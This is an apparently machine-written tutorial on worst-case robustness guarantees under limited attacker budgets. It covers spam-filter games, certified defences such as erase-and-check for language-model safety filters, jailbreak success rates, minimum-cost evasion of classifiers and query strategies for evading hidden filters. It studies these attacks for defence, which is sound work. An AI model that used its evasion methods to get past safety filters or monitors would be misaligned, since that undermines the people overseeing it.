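# Worst-case guarantees for adversarial robustness when the attacker's budget is limited

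## What a worst-case guarantee says

Adversarial robustness is the study of how machine-learning systems behave when somebody chooses the inputs to make them fail. It covers spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition and, more recently, the safeguards around language models. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers attack a system and count how often they succeed. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that every attack in a stated set leaves the defender's loss at or below a stated bound. Such proofs nearly always assume that the attacker has a limited budget, because an attacker who can change anything, including the system itself, can beat any defence.

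The field's first worked example was spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tested a standard filter of the time, which scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in ordinary mail and blocks a message if its total score is too high. Their simulated spammer could add words but not remove any. It lost one unit for each added word and gained 20 for each message that got through, so it was worth adding up to 20 words. The filter let through 94 of 481 spam messages before the edits and all 481 afterward. A second filter, built to expect exactly those edits, let through 93.

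That is a good result, but it is not a guarantee, because the spammer in the experiment had worked out the edits against the first filter and did not know the second one existed.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee for a safety filter against attackers who add tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) to a harmful request so that the filter no longer detects it. The procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to some number *d*. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the filter detects the bare request and the attacker appends at most *d* tokens, one of the versions checked is the bare request, so the procedure blocks the prompt whichever tokens the attacker chose. With the language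 model Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure catches 92% of a standard set of harmful prompts. At *d* = 20, the proof guarantees that it still catches at least 92% of them when any 20 or fewer tokens are added at the end.

### The four slots

Guarantees of this kind all fit one sentence:

> For every attack in set A costing at most B, against defence D, the loss is at most v.

For erase-and-check, A is appending tokens, B is 20 tokens, D is the whole procedure including its filter, and v is 8% of the harmful prompts getting through.

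People tend to assume that A includes more attacks than it does. The proof above, for example, does not cover a reworded request, because deleting tokens from a rewording may not recover the original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar criticism of work on images, much of which dealt with changes too small for a person to notice. Many real attackers don't need to hide their changes. One of the paper's examples is someone trying to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. Viewers will accept cropping, or footage from a camera pointed at a television, as long as they can see the fight. A correct proof about imperceptible changes can offer no protection against this attacker.

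B needs a unit, and the literature variously uses tokens, altered pixels, queries to the system, corrupted training examples, computing time and money. Often each change uses a fixed amount of the budget, as with the spammer's words. The guarantee does not cover attacks that exceed B, so the proof no longer applies if the spammer uses a 21st token, though the filter may still work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) holds that an attack outside the stated limits does not count as breaking a defence, even if it shows that the defence has little practical use. The paper calls the full statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do the threat model.

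D means the entire defended system, because a proof or test of one component does not transfer to the whole. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked a language model together with its input filter and succeeded 88% of the time. When they developed the same attack against the model alone and then tried it on the defended system, it succeeded 8% of the time.

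That leaves v, a bound on a loss which somebody has to define and which may count only one kind of mistake. A filter that blocks everything achieves v = 0. Kumar and colleagues prove nothing about harmless prompts; they measured those separately, and 97% got through at *d* = 20. There is also an average inside the 8%, which shows up once the sentence goes into symbols:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x),\; c(x,x') \le B} L\big(D(x'),\,y\big)\Big] \le v$$

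Here *x* is a starting message, *y* its correct label, *x′* an edited version, *c* the cost of the edit and *L* the loss. Apart from notation, the left-hand side is one of the standard definitions of robustness that Carlini and colleagues give. The attacker chooses the edit that maximizes the loss, but does not choose the starting message, which the expectation averages over. An attacker who could choose it would need no budget, because they could start with a prompt among the 8% that the filter misses without any edits.

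Rules for AI systems could take much the same form. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) recommends that rules set a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary, instead of demanding that a system never output some kind of content.

### What people mistake for a guarantee

The commonest mistake is to read a clean test as a proof. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal: the defender has to show that no attack works, and a failed attack shows only that this one did not. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes the point about any test that uses a fixed attack. The result matters only as far as one would expect that attack to find failures where they exist. Chen and colleagues show how much can hang on this. They tried four defences on each of three language models,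 using a strong attack with full access to the system and 50 harmful prompts. In eleven of the twelve combinations the defended model refused none of them. In the twelfth it refused one. (They counted anything that did not look like a refusal as a success for the attacker, which is a generous way to count.)

Averages over random inputs are also inadequate because an attacker searches for failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. In a million trials, the chance of seeing even one failure is just under 0.1%. That may be acceptable if failures will only ever arise by chance, but not if someone is looking for them. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the damage: if a fraction α of uses come from an adversary, who succeeds with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ, however low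 the average error. Suppose, for example, that one use in 10,000 is hostile, half of those attacks succeed, and each success causes a loss of a million dollars. The bound is then $50 per use, and no improvement in accuracy on ordinary traffic will lower it.

A bound that holds with high probability is much closer to a true worst-case guarantee, and is often the best available. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of proof methods for neural networks, separates deterministic verification, which never passes a vulnerable input, from probabilistic verification, which rejects a vulnerable input with a probability such as 99.9%. Randomised smoothing, which averages a system's answers over many randomly altered copies of the input, is probabilistic. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that an unlucky sample makes the check pass a vulnerable input, so a check run on 10,000 vulnerable inputs may wrongly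 pass about ten. Even the 92% for erase-and-check holds only with high probability, because Llama 2 answers with some randomness. Kumar and colleagues estimated the figure from 60,000 samples, with an error below one percentage point at 99.9% confidence. When they used a small deterministic classifier as the filter, the certified figure no longer depended on chance, and it rose to 100% of the same prompts.

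### Bounds from above and from below

The true robustness of a system is the share of inputs on which no attack within the budget succeeds. For all but small systems, this share is usually impossible to compute, so researchers bound it from above and below.

An attack that succeeds settles the matter for that input. An attack that fails settles nothing, since a better one may exist. The share of inputs that survive testing can therefore be too high but never too low. Proofs err in the opposite direction. A certificate, meaning a proved bound for one particular input, puts that input beyond doubt, while an input without a certificate may be vulnerable or may simply have defeated a crude method of proof. Hence:

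$$\text{share certified} \;\le\; \text{true robustness} \;\le\; \text{share that survived attack}$$

Better attacks lower the right-hand figure, and better proofs raise the left-hand one. Li and colleagues explain why the two are rarely equal. Exact verification of a neural network is NP-complete, and the exact methods they survey do not scale to networks of ordinary size. Approximate methods take less computation but leave many robust inputs uncertified.

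The gap between measured and proven robustness can be very wide. Chen and colleagues also attacked defences that randomly mask or swap parts of a prompt before the model reads it. The attack that had broken the fixed defences left between 62% and 88% of prompts safe. Despite this result, they argue that the true robustness should be low, because twenty added tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean to a safety detector, and that the randomness only hindered the attack's search. Their proofs cover much smaller changes. The certified radius, the largest change for which a certificate still holds, averaged 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o with changes allowed anywhere, and 6.41 tokens for one based on Llama 3 with changes confined to an added suffix. For changes between those sizes and twenty tokens, the evidence does not show whether the defences hold.

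### The guarantee as a game

Since the attacker in a worst-case guarantee always finds the best attack available, game theory is a natural language for the problem. Spam again provides the example. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, describe how spammers in 2005 began to put their text inside images, where filters that read words could not see it. Imagine a mail provider that can afford only one check per message, for text or for images. The percentages, which are made up, give the share of spam that gets through:

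| | Spammer sends text | Spammer sends images |
|---|---|---|
| Provider checks text | 10% | 90% |
| Provider checks images | 70% | 30% |

Each row is a strategy for the provider and each column a strategy for the spammer. The game is zero-sum, which means that "one player wins whatever the other player loses", as the NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, puts it. A player's best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. If the provider always checks text, the spammer's best response is to send images, and 90% gets through. If the provider always checks images, the spammer's best response is to send text, and 70% gets through. The best fixed rule is therefore to always check images, which guarantees a loss of no more than 70%.

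The provider can do better with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. If it checks text on a random third of messages and images on the rest, text spam gets through with probability ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 70% = 50%, and image spam with probability ⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 30% = 50%. The spammer can also guarantee 50% by tossing a fair coin between text and images. Neither side can guarantee a better result, so 50% is the game value. The lecture notes *Zero-sum games* point out that a game may have no value when both players stick to fixed choices, but that every finite zero-sum game has one when they may mix, a result called the minimax theorem.

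In the four-slot form, A is the two kinds of spam, B is one message, D is the provider's lottery and v is an expected loss of 50%. The bound holds even if the spammer knows the odds, as long as they cannot see the draw for a particular message. It fails if they invent a third kind of spam, because the table then omits part of A.

Real attackers' goals are seldom the exact opposite of the defender's. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of someone trying to get past a face recognition system into a secure building, who needs to be mistaken specifically for someone with access. A zero-sum bound still holds against this attacker because it covers every attack in A, whatever the motive. But the bound may be much more pessimistic than necessary. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio make this objection to worst-case defences in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*.

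### From spam filters to language models

Dalvi and colleagues framed spam filtering as a game in 2004, though as Dritsoula and colleagues note, they worked out only best responses, with each side adapting once. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* soon followed, with attackers who must first learn what the filter does. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more broadly whether machine learning could be secure at all. Many later papers date the field from 2014, when work by Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention by showing that a change to an image too slight for a person to see could make a leading neural network mislabel it. Biggio and Roli object to that date. Dozens of defences followed, but other researchers quickly broke most of them, which pushed some of the field towards proofs. By 2023 the same kind of attack had reached language models. Kumar and colleagues cite a method by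 Zou and colleagues that succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 with 20 added tokens. In August 2026 the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that multiple frontier models still missed a minimal standard for resisting readily available jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey from June, describes the robustness of current models under strong attack as bounded rather than absolute, and warns that test results depend on the attack budget.

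### What the guarantees take for granted

A proof can be valid and still mislead if the world does not match its premises. Five of them recur.

1. The defender knows the attacker's budget. In practice somebody has to pick B. The 20 words in the spam experiment came from a payoff that Dalvi and colleagues assumed. Carlini and colleagues concede that the usual cap on changes to an image is a poor match for real threats, and defend it mainly because it is precise enough to work with.

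2. The attacker knows the defence. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic. Security engineers assume it on purpose, under a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle, because secrets about a design tend to leak. If the premise is false, a guarantee proved under it still holds. A guarantee that relies on the attacker's ignorance has no such safety margin.

3. The defence stays fixed. Dalvi and colleagues also let filter and spammer retrain in turn, and when the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled. Gilmer and colleagues observe that whoever moves second has a large advantage, so a defender who can respond to attacks is in a different game from one who has to anticipate them all.

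4. The attacker gets one try. Suppose a defence lets through 5% of attempts, each independent of the last. Someone who tries 50 times gets through at least once with a probability of about 92%.

5. The measured loss is the harm that matters. Studies of language models usually leave it to another model to judge whether an output is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against 6,642 human labels and found that under attack they did on average only slightly better than chance. Many attacks owed part of their reported success to harmless answers that the judge had marked as harmful. A bound on what the judge counts can therefore sit a long way from a bound on actual harm.

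## Attack budgets and linear costs

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment paid one unit for each added word, whichever word it was. Real changes have different prices. Taking the product's name out of an advertisement hurts sales more than taking out an adjective. The simplest way to allow for this is a linear cost, which adds up over the changes made, each at a fixed price per unit. Lowd and Meek define it as

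$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^A|$$

Here $x^A$ is the input the attacker would most like to send, such as the e-mail with the best sales pitch, and $x$ is the input they actually send. The value $x_i$ is the *i*-th feature of $x$, a measurable property such as how often a certain word appears. The positive number $a_i$ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit.

### How far a budget can move a score

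A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight $w_i$, adding up the results and subtracting a threshold. Suppose the system blocks any input whose score is above zero. Many spam filters work this way. The attacker starts with a score of $s$ and has to bring it down to zero.

Moving feature *i* by one unit changes the score by $|w_i|$ and costs $a_i$, so each unit of budget spent on that feature buys a reduction of $|w_i|/a_i$. If features can move without limit, the attacker should spend everything on the feature with the highest ratio. For any set of changes $\delta$ that costs at most *B*, the fall in the score is at most

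$$\sum_i |w_i||\delta_i| \;=\; \sum_i \frac{|w_i|}{a_i}\,a_i|\delta_i| \;\le\; B\,\max_i \frac{|w_i|}{a_i}$$

The input is therefore safe if *s* exceeds *B* times the largest $|w_i|/a_i$. This guarantee is exact, because whenever the condition fails, an attacker who spends the whole budget on the feature with the largest ratio succeeds. The minimum cost of evasion is *s* divided by that ratio. Lowd and Meek call this the minimal adversarial cost, and it is the certified radius measured by the attacker's cost function.

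For example, an input has a score of 3.5 and three features with weights 3, 2 and 1, which cost 3, 1 and 1 per unit of change. The ratios of weight to cost are 1, 2 and 1, so changing the second feature lowers the score most per unit of cost, although the first has the largest weight. Changing the second feature by 1.75 units brings the score to zero at a cost of 1.75.

The amount a feature can change is often limited; a word, for example, is either in the message or not. Suppose that each of the three features can move by at most one unit. The attacker now faces a fractional knapsack problem, which means filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load when items can be divided. The best method is to change the features with the best ratios first, since shifting budget from a worse ratio to a better one never weakens the attack. The attacker moves the second feature by the full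 unit at a cost of 1, which lowers the score to 1.5. The other two features both have a ratio of 1, so removing the remaining 1.5 costs 1.5 however the attacker splits it between them, for a total cost of 2.5.

The answer differs again if features cannot be partly changed. Changing the second and third features has a total cost of 2 but lowers the score by only 3, so every successful attack must change the first feature and at least one other. The lowest cost for such a pair is 4.

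The whole-number knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, so a defender with thousands of features may prefer to calculate the fractional answer. This is safe because the fractional version also allows every whole change. It is also pessimistic. With a budget of 3, the fractional calculation cannot certify this input, though no attack with whole changes succeeds. The gap is at most the cost of fully changing one feature, because choosing features in order leaves at most one partly changed. Chen and colleagues base their certificates for language models on the same two kinds of knapsack problem.

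### Norms and budgeted sets

Researchers who work on images usually state the budget as a norm, a measure of the overall size of a change, and not as a list of prices. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of the individual changes, so it is a linear cost with every price set to 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, so a limit on it caps each feature separately and sets no total. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. For a linear classifier all of them give exact guarantees, and the example above shows how much the choice matters:

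| Limit on the attacker | Most the score can fall | Smallest budget that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 6 per unit | 0.58 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ₂) | 3.74 per unit | 0.94 |
| Total change, equal prices (ℓ₁) | 3 per unit | 1.17 |
| Total cost, prices 3, 1, 1 | 2 per unit | 1.75 |
| The same, one unit per feature | 2 for the first unit, then 1 per unit | 2.5 |
| The same, whole changes only | depends on the combination | 4 |

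The classifier and the input are the same in every row, so a certificate of 2.5 in one unit is not stronger than a certificate of 0.58 in another. Comparing them requires knowing what attackers can do. The costs also determine which feature the attacker changes. At equal costs the attacker changes the first feature, but at costs of 3, 1 and 1 they leave it alone as long as the second can still move.

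Costs that differ across input dimensions have a counterpart in randomised smoothing. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) proves certificates for noise that is wider in some input dimensions than in others. The certificate divides the change in each dimension by the noise width there, then limits the norm of the result. With the ℓ₁ norm, this is a linear cost whose coefficient in each dimension is one over the noise width. But the defender chooses the widths, and if the resulting coefficients don't match the attacker's real costs, the certificate may cover large changes in dimensions where the attacker's costs are high and only very small ones where they are low.

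In operations research, Bertsimas and Sim combined a total budget with a cap on each feature in 2004, when they introduced the budgeted uncertainty set. A planner uses it to limit the sum of the deviations of uncertain numbers from their expected values. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) defines the classical set as the points that satisfy both an ℓ₁ limit and an ℓ∞ limit, which is the capped knapsack above with equal prices. The uncertain numbers may be costs that nobody knows yet rather than an attacker's changes, and the budget then expresses the planner's belief that they will not all turn out badly at once.

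Budgeted uncertainty is appealing partly because if a planner can solve a combinatorial problem (one of choosing among discrete options) in polynomial time, they can also solve the version with budgeted uncertainty in polynomial time, as *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) notes. This advantage can disappear when changes have different weights in the budget. *Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems Under Budgeted Interdiction Uncertainty* (Goerigk and Khosravi, 2023) studies this case for problems whose constraints or objectives count items. The adversary can still find the worst case in linear time, but the planner's problem becomes NP-hard and, in general, hard even to approximate well. Some of the paper's formulations still scaled fairly well in experiments.

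### Where the prices come from

A guarantee in units of cost also depends on assigning the right cost to each change. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) bases the cost of changing a phishing website on how long the change takes. A change that the site's operator can make within a day, such as editing the page, costs one unit, while one that takes weeks, such as building up traffic, costs four. The paper's reasoning is that most phishing campaigns are over within three days, so slow changes are close to useless.

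Allagan and colleagues used a standard set of 11,055 websites, described by 30 features that are each rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The attacker could only move features towards legitimate. Four kinds of classifier were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate on ordinary test data. For 300 phishing sites that all four had caught, Allagan and colleagues computed the exact minimum-cost evasion. The median cost was 2 for every classifier, and more than 80% of the changes were to three low-cost features.

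The search covers every permitted combination up to a budget of 18, so its results are guarantees for the tested sites against those attacks. The share of sites with a minimum evasion cost above *B* is exactly the share that no attacker with a budget of *B* can get past the classifier. On the full set of features, about 31% of caught sites could evade the classifier with a budget of one unit.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that the economics of the features governs robustness, and that no classifier can do better unless the features or their prices change. The proof shows only that if a share α of the caught sites can get through with one change at the lowest price, then at least a share α has a cheapest evasion at or below that price. That is nearly true by definition, and α depends on the classifier. A classifier that ignored every cheap feature would have an α of zero at that price,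 though it would probably be less accurate. The experiment does show that four standard classifiers, all trained for accuracy, relied on the same cheap features.

Removing some of the cheap features did not raise the median, which stayed at 2 for a set of eight features chosen mostly because they are slow to change. That set still contained one cheap feature. When the attacker was also barred from making slow features fully legitimate, between 17% and 19% of sites became impossible to disguise from the classifiers built from many decision trees, but the median for the remaining sites was still 2.

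To judge whether an evasion cost of 2 is high, the defender needs to know the attacker's budget in the same unit. Doubling every price would double every evasion cost without making anyone safer. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* studies how to build a budgeted set from past observations and still guarantee performance, which is a sensible approach when the uncertainty is about demand or travel times. Records of attacks are harder to use because they show only what attackers spent against earlier defences, and an attacker who never needed more than two units may have had a budget of ten.

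### A cap on each input or on the average

So far *B* has applied to each input separately. That suits a limit set by the input itself, such as how far a message can change and still sell something, but not a limit on money or working time, which an attacker can shift between inputs. A spammer with $1,000 for a campaign can spend nothing on most messages and a great deal on a few.

Suppose a filter blocks four kinds of spam, which arrive in equal numbers and cost at least 1, 2, 3 and 10 per message to disguise. If the spammer can spend at most 2 on any message, the first two kinds get through, which is 50% of the total. If the spammer can spend 2 per message *on average*, disguising all of the first three kinds uses 1.5 of that, and the remaining 0.5 is enough to disguise a fifth of the fourth kind, so 80% gets through. This is another fractional knapsack problem, with messages in place of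 features.

A bound for an average budget also covers a per-input cap of the same size, because an attacker who never exceeds 2 on any input cannot average more than 2. The reverse does not hold, as the example shows. A defender who isn't sure which limit applies should therefore prove the bound for the average and accept a weaker guarantee. This calculation still treats every message as equally valuable. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) drops that assumption and reports that training against an attacker with a fixed budget can be a poor defence against one who goes after the most valuable targets.

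An average budget is awkward to calculate with because it ties all the inputs together: what the attacker can do to one message depends on what they spent on the others. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, remove this difficulty with Lagrangian duality, which replaces a limit with a price. (They state the limit as a Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of turning one distribution of data into another.) Let the attacker spend freely, but charge them γ units of loss for each unit of cost. Starting from input $z_0$, the most they can gain after paying is

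$$\phi_\gamma(z_0) = \max_z \{\,\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\,\}$$

where $\ell$ is the defender's loss and $c$ the cost of the change. Now consider any attack whose average cost is at most ρ. Its average loss equals its average gain after paying, plus γ times its average cost. The first part is at most the average of $\phi_\gamma$, and the second is at most γρ. So every price gives a valid upper bound on the damage. The duality theorem adds that the best price gives the exact answer:

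$$\max_{\text{average cost} \,\le\, \rho} \mathbb{E}[\ell(z)] \;=\; \min_{\gamma \ge 0}\, \big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma(z_0)]\big\}$$

In the spam example, let the loss be 1 for a message that gets through and 0 otherwise, and let ρ = 2. With a penalty rate of γ = 0.1, the attacker's gains minus the penalty are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 for the four kinds of message, which average 0.6. Adding γρ = 0.2 gives 0.8, which matches the 80% found above. Other values of γ give valid but weaker bounds, such as 90% at γ = 0.05 and about 92% at γ = ⅓.

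A defender who is unsure of the attacker's budget can use the best value of γ to see how much a wrong estimate would matter. At γ = 0.1, each one-unit increase in the average budget lets another 10% of messages through, until the filter stops nothing at an average of 4.

For neural networks, the main benefit is that each input can be handled separately. Sinha and colleagues show that if the loss is smooth and the penalty for changing the input is high enough, the attacker's problem for each input has a single peak, which standard methods find quickly. A high penalty corresponds to a small budget. At lower penalties there may be many peaks, and their method becomes a heuristic, like competing methods. The single-peak argument doesn't apply to networks built from ReLUs, however high the penalty, because ReLUs, a common component, have a sharp corner in their response that makes these networks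 non-smooth.

The duality theorem covers linear costs, but the single-peak argument does not, because it needs a cost that curves upwards, such as the squared distance that Sinha and colleagues use. In their test on images of handwritten digits, the argument applied to 98% of the training images at the chosen penalty. The bound was close to the estimated worst-case loss near the budget that training had achieved. But the published comparison omits the sampling-error term, and Sinha and colleagues concede that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

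### Whether hiding the classifier raises the cost

All of these calculations assume the attacker knows the weights. An attacker who doesn't know them might choose an evasion with a higher cost than necessary, or give up. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find an evasion with close to the minimum cost. In each query, the attacker submits an input and sees whether the system blocks it. The attacker starts with the cost function, one blocked input and one accepted input.

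For linear classifiers with continuous features, they proved that the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε above zero. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. For features that are either present or absent, they proved a factor of 2 if every change has the same cost. Here it is NP-complete even to determine whether a given feature can ever affect the answer, so the attacker finds a low-cost evasion without fully learning the classifier. The proof shows that any evasion with more than twice the minimum number of changes contains either an unnecessary change or a pair of changes that a single different change could replace.

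They then tested the second result on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list:

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the cheapest | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
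| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

Even in the worst run, the attack's cost was only 50% above the minimum, compared with the proven bound of 100%. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first feature that mattered (16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek expect that a real attacker would get around this by starting from another pair of messages.

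So secrecy typically added 11% to 17% to the cost of the disguise, plus the price of the queries. That price can be small per message. If each query cost one cent, 261,000 queries would cost $2,610, or about a quarter of a cent per message for a spammer who sends the result a million times.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to any classifier whose blocked or accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere. If the blocked set is convex and the cost is linear, some minimum-cost evasion changes only one feature, as in the uncapped example above, so with *D* features the attacker has only 2*D* directions to consider. The search needs at most on the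 order of $L + \sqrt{L}\,D$ queries, where *L* is the number of halving steps needed to reach the desired accuracy. In the worst case, any method needs at least $\max(D, L)$ queries.

If the accepted set is convex instead, their randomised method needs on the order of $D^5$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This counts as efficient in theory, but with 1,000 features it means about $10^{15}$ queries, which any mail provider would notice.

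The number of queries an attacker needs can depend heavily on whether the cost is linear. Suppose there are 100 features and the blocked set is convex, and the attacker initially knows the minimum cost to within a factor of 100 and wants to get within 10% of it. Under a linear cost, 1,200 queries are enough, whereas under straight-line distance, Nelson and colleagues' lower bound is about $10^{37}$ queries in the worst case.

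This bound is hard for defenders to use. It applies to the worst-case convex classifier, so it does not protect a linear one, whose weights the attacker can learn by Lowd and Meek's method and then use with any reasonable cost function. It also does not stop an attacker who will accept an evasion well beyond the minimum distance. With 100 features, an evasion at slightly more than ten times that distance is still easy to find.

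Both sets of results assume a fixed classifier that gives the same answer every time, and an attacker who knows the features and can query any combination of them. Real attackers have to send an e-mail, and may not be able to write one with the features they want. The answers they get may also be noisy or only partly visible. Nelson and colleagues list these obstacles, and leave open whether the search would work against a classifier that learns while the attacker is querying it. Their theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee based on secrecy, but don't show that every hidden filter is easy to evade.

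Queries can also differ in cost. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, studied attacks on image classifiers in which a query that the system flags costs more than one it lets pass. The total cost is again linear, with the two kinds of query in place of features. Their example is a social network that suspends an account after ten flagged posts and allows 2,400 posts a day. Earlier attacks ignored the cost of unflagged queries and made about a million of them for every hundred flagged ones. If the attacker needs a new account each time they reach either limit, the hundred flagged queries use up 10 accounts and the million unflagged ones about 400. Attacks that took both costs into account did better, by up to 40% in some settings. A defender who penalizes only flagged queries doesn't change the cost of unflagged ones, which used up most of the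 accounts in this example.

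## Certificates for bounded changes to an input

For a linear classifier, a single division gives the size of the smallest change to an input that evades it. A neural network has no such formula, because it passes the input through many linear steps with nonlinear steps in between. The two main ways to certify a network are bound propagation and randomised smoothing. Bound propagation calculates limits on the score that the network can produce for any permitted input. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and proves that a small change to the input cannot alter the majority vote.

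### Bound propagation by hand

Here is a network with two inputs and two hidden units, which blocks an input if its score is above zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2 + 1$$

The input is (2, 1), so the hidden units are 3 and 1 and the score is 3. If the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 1, $x_1$ lies between 1 and 3, and $x_2$ between 0 and 2.

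The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible values through each step. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 1 and 5, and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ between −1 and 3. Replacing negative values with zero puts $h_1$ between 1 and 5 and $h_2$ between 0 and 3. The score is therefore at least 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which is too low for a certificate.

No attack succeeds, because the attacker needs $x_1 = 1$ to get $h_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 3$ to get $h_2 = 3$, and can't do both at once. But the interval method still treats the two hidden units as if they could vary independently.

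Tighter relaxations keep the connection by bounding each unit with a linear function of the inputs. The first unit is never cut off at zero, so it equals $x_1 + x_2$. The second has a bend, and a straight line drawn over the bend gives $h_2 \le \tfrac34(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$. Substituting both,

$$\text{score} \;\ge\; \tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac74 x_2 + \tfrac14 \;\ge\; \tfrac12$$

and the input is certified. Exact verification handles the two sides of the bend separately. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the score is $2x_2 + 1$, which is at least 1. Otherwise it is $x_1 + x_2 + 1$, which is more than 3. The true minimum is 1.

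Each unit that might fall on either side of its bend doubles the number of cases, so 100 such units give about $10^{30}$. Good solvers rule out most cases early, but exact verification is NP-complete, and no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. Claims that it must take exponential time in the worst case need a stronger assumption. This was usually the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* recounts that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which removed that support. Verification is still not easy, because it remains NP-complete and an algorithm can beat exponential time yet be far too slow for a network with millions of units.

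A Lipschitz constant gives a faster bound. This is a number *K* such that the score changes by at most *K* per unit of straight-line distance, so an input with score *s* has a certified radius of at least *s*/*K*. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch distances gives a valid *K*. In the example, the hidden layer and the output step each stretch distances by at most √2, so *K* is 2 and the radius is 3/2. This radius is exact, since lowering $x_2$ by 1.5 brings the score to zero, but only because this hidden layer stretches all directions equally before the bends. Ordinary layers stretch some directions much more than others, and multiplying their worst cases can make *K* so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful.

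*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds networks around the certificate. The networks' matrices are orthogonal, meaning they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so *K* is 1 at any depth. These networks have up to two billion parameters, while most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million. Certifying an image takes one pass through the network and no sampling.

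### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose internals the defender cannot see. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to the classifier that takes this vote and does not extend to the original classifier.

Suppose a share $p_A$ of an input's noisy copies get the label A, and the attacker then moves the input by a distance *d*. The proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier with the same $p_A$ whose share of A labels falls most after the move. Noisy copies of the original input form a cloud around it, and noisy copies of the altered input form an identical cloud centred *d* away. The worst-case classifier gives the label A to points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the new one, because these add a lot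 to $p_A$ but little to the share after the attack. Chen and colleagues derive the shape of this set of points. With Gaussian noise, the ratio between the two densities depends only on how far a point lies along the line joining the two centres, so the set is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that line.

That side must contain a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, which puts the boundary at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original input. (Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.) The attack brings the centre *d* closer to the boundary, so the share of copies with label A is still at least

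$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\big)$$

By the same argument, a runner-up B that started with a share of at most $p_B$ can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. A keeps its lead as long as the first number is larger, which holds for every *d* below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

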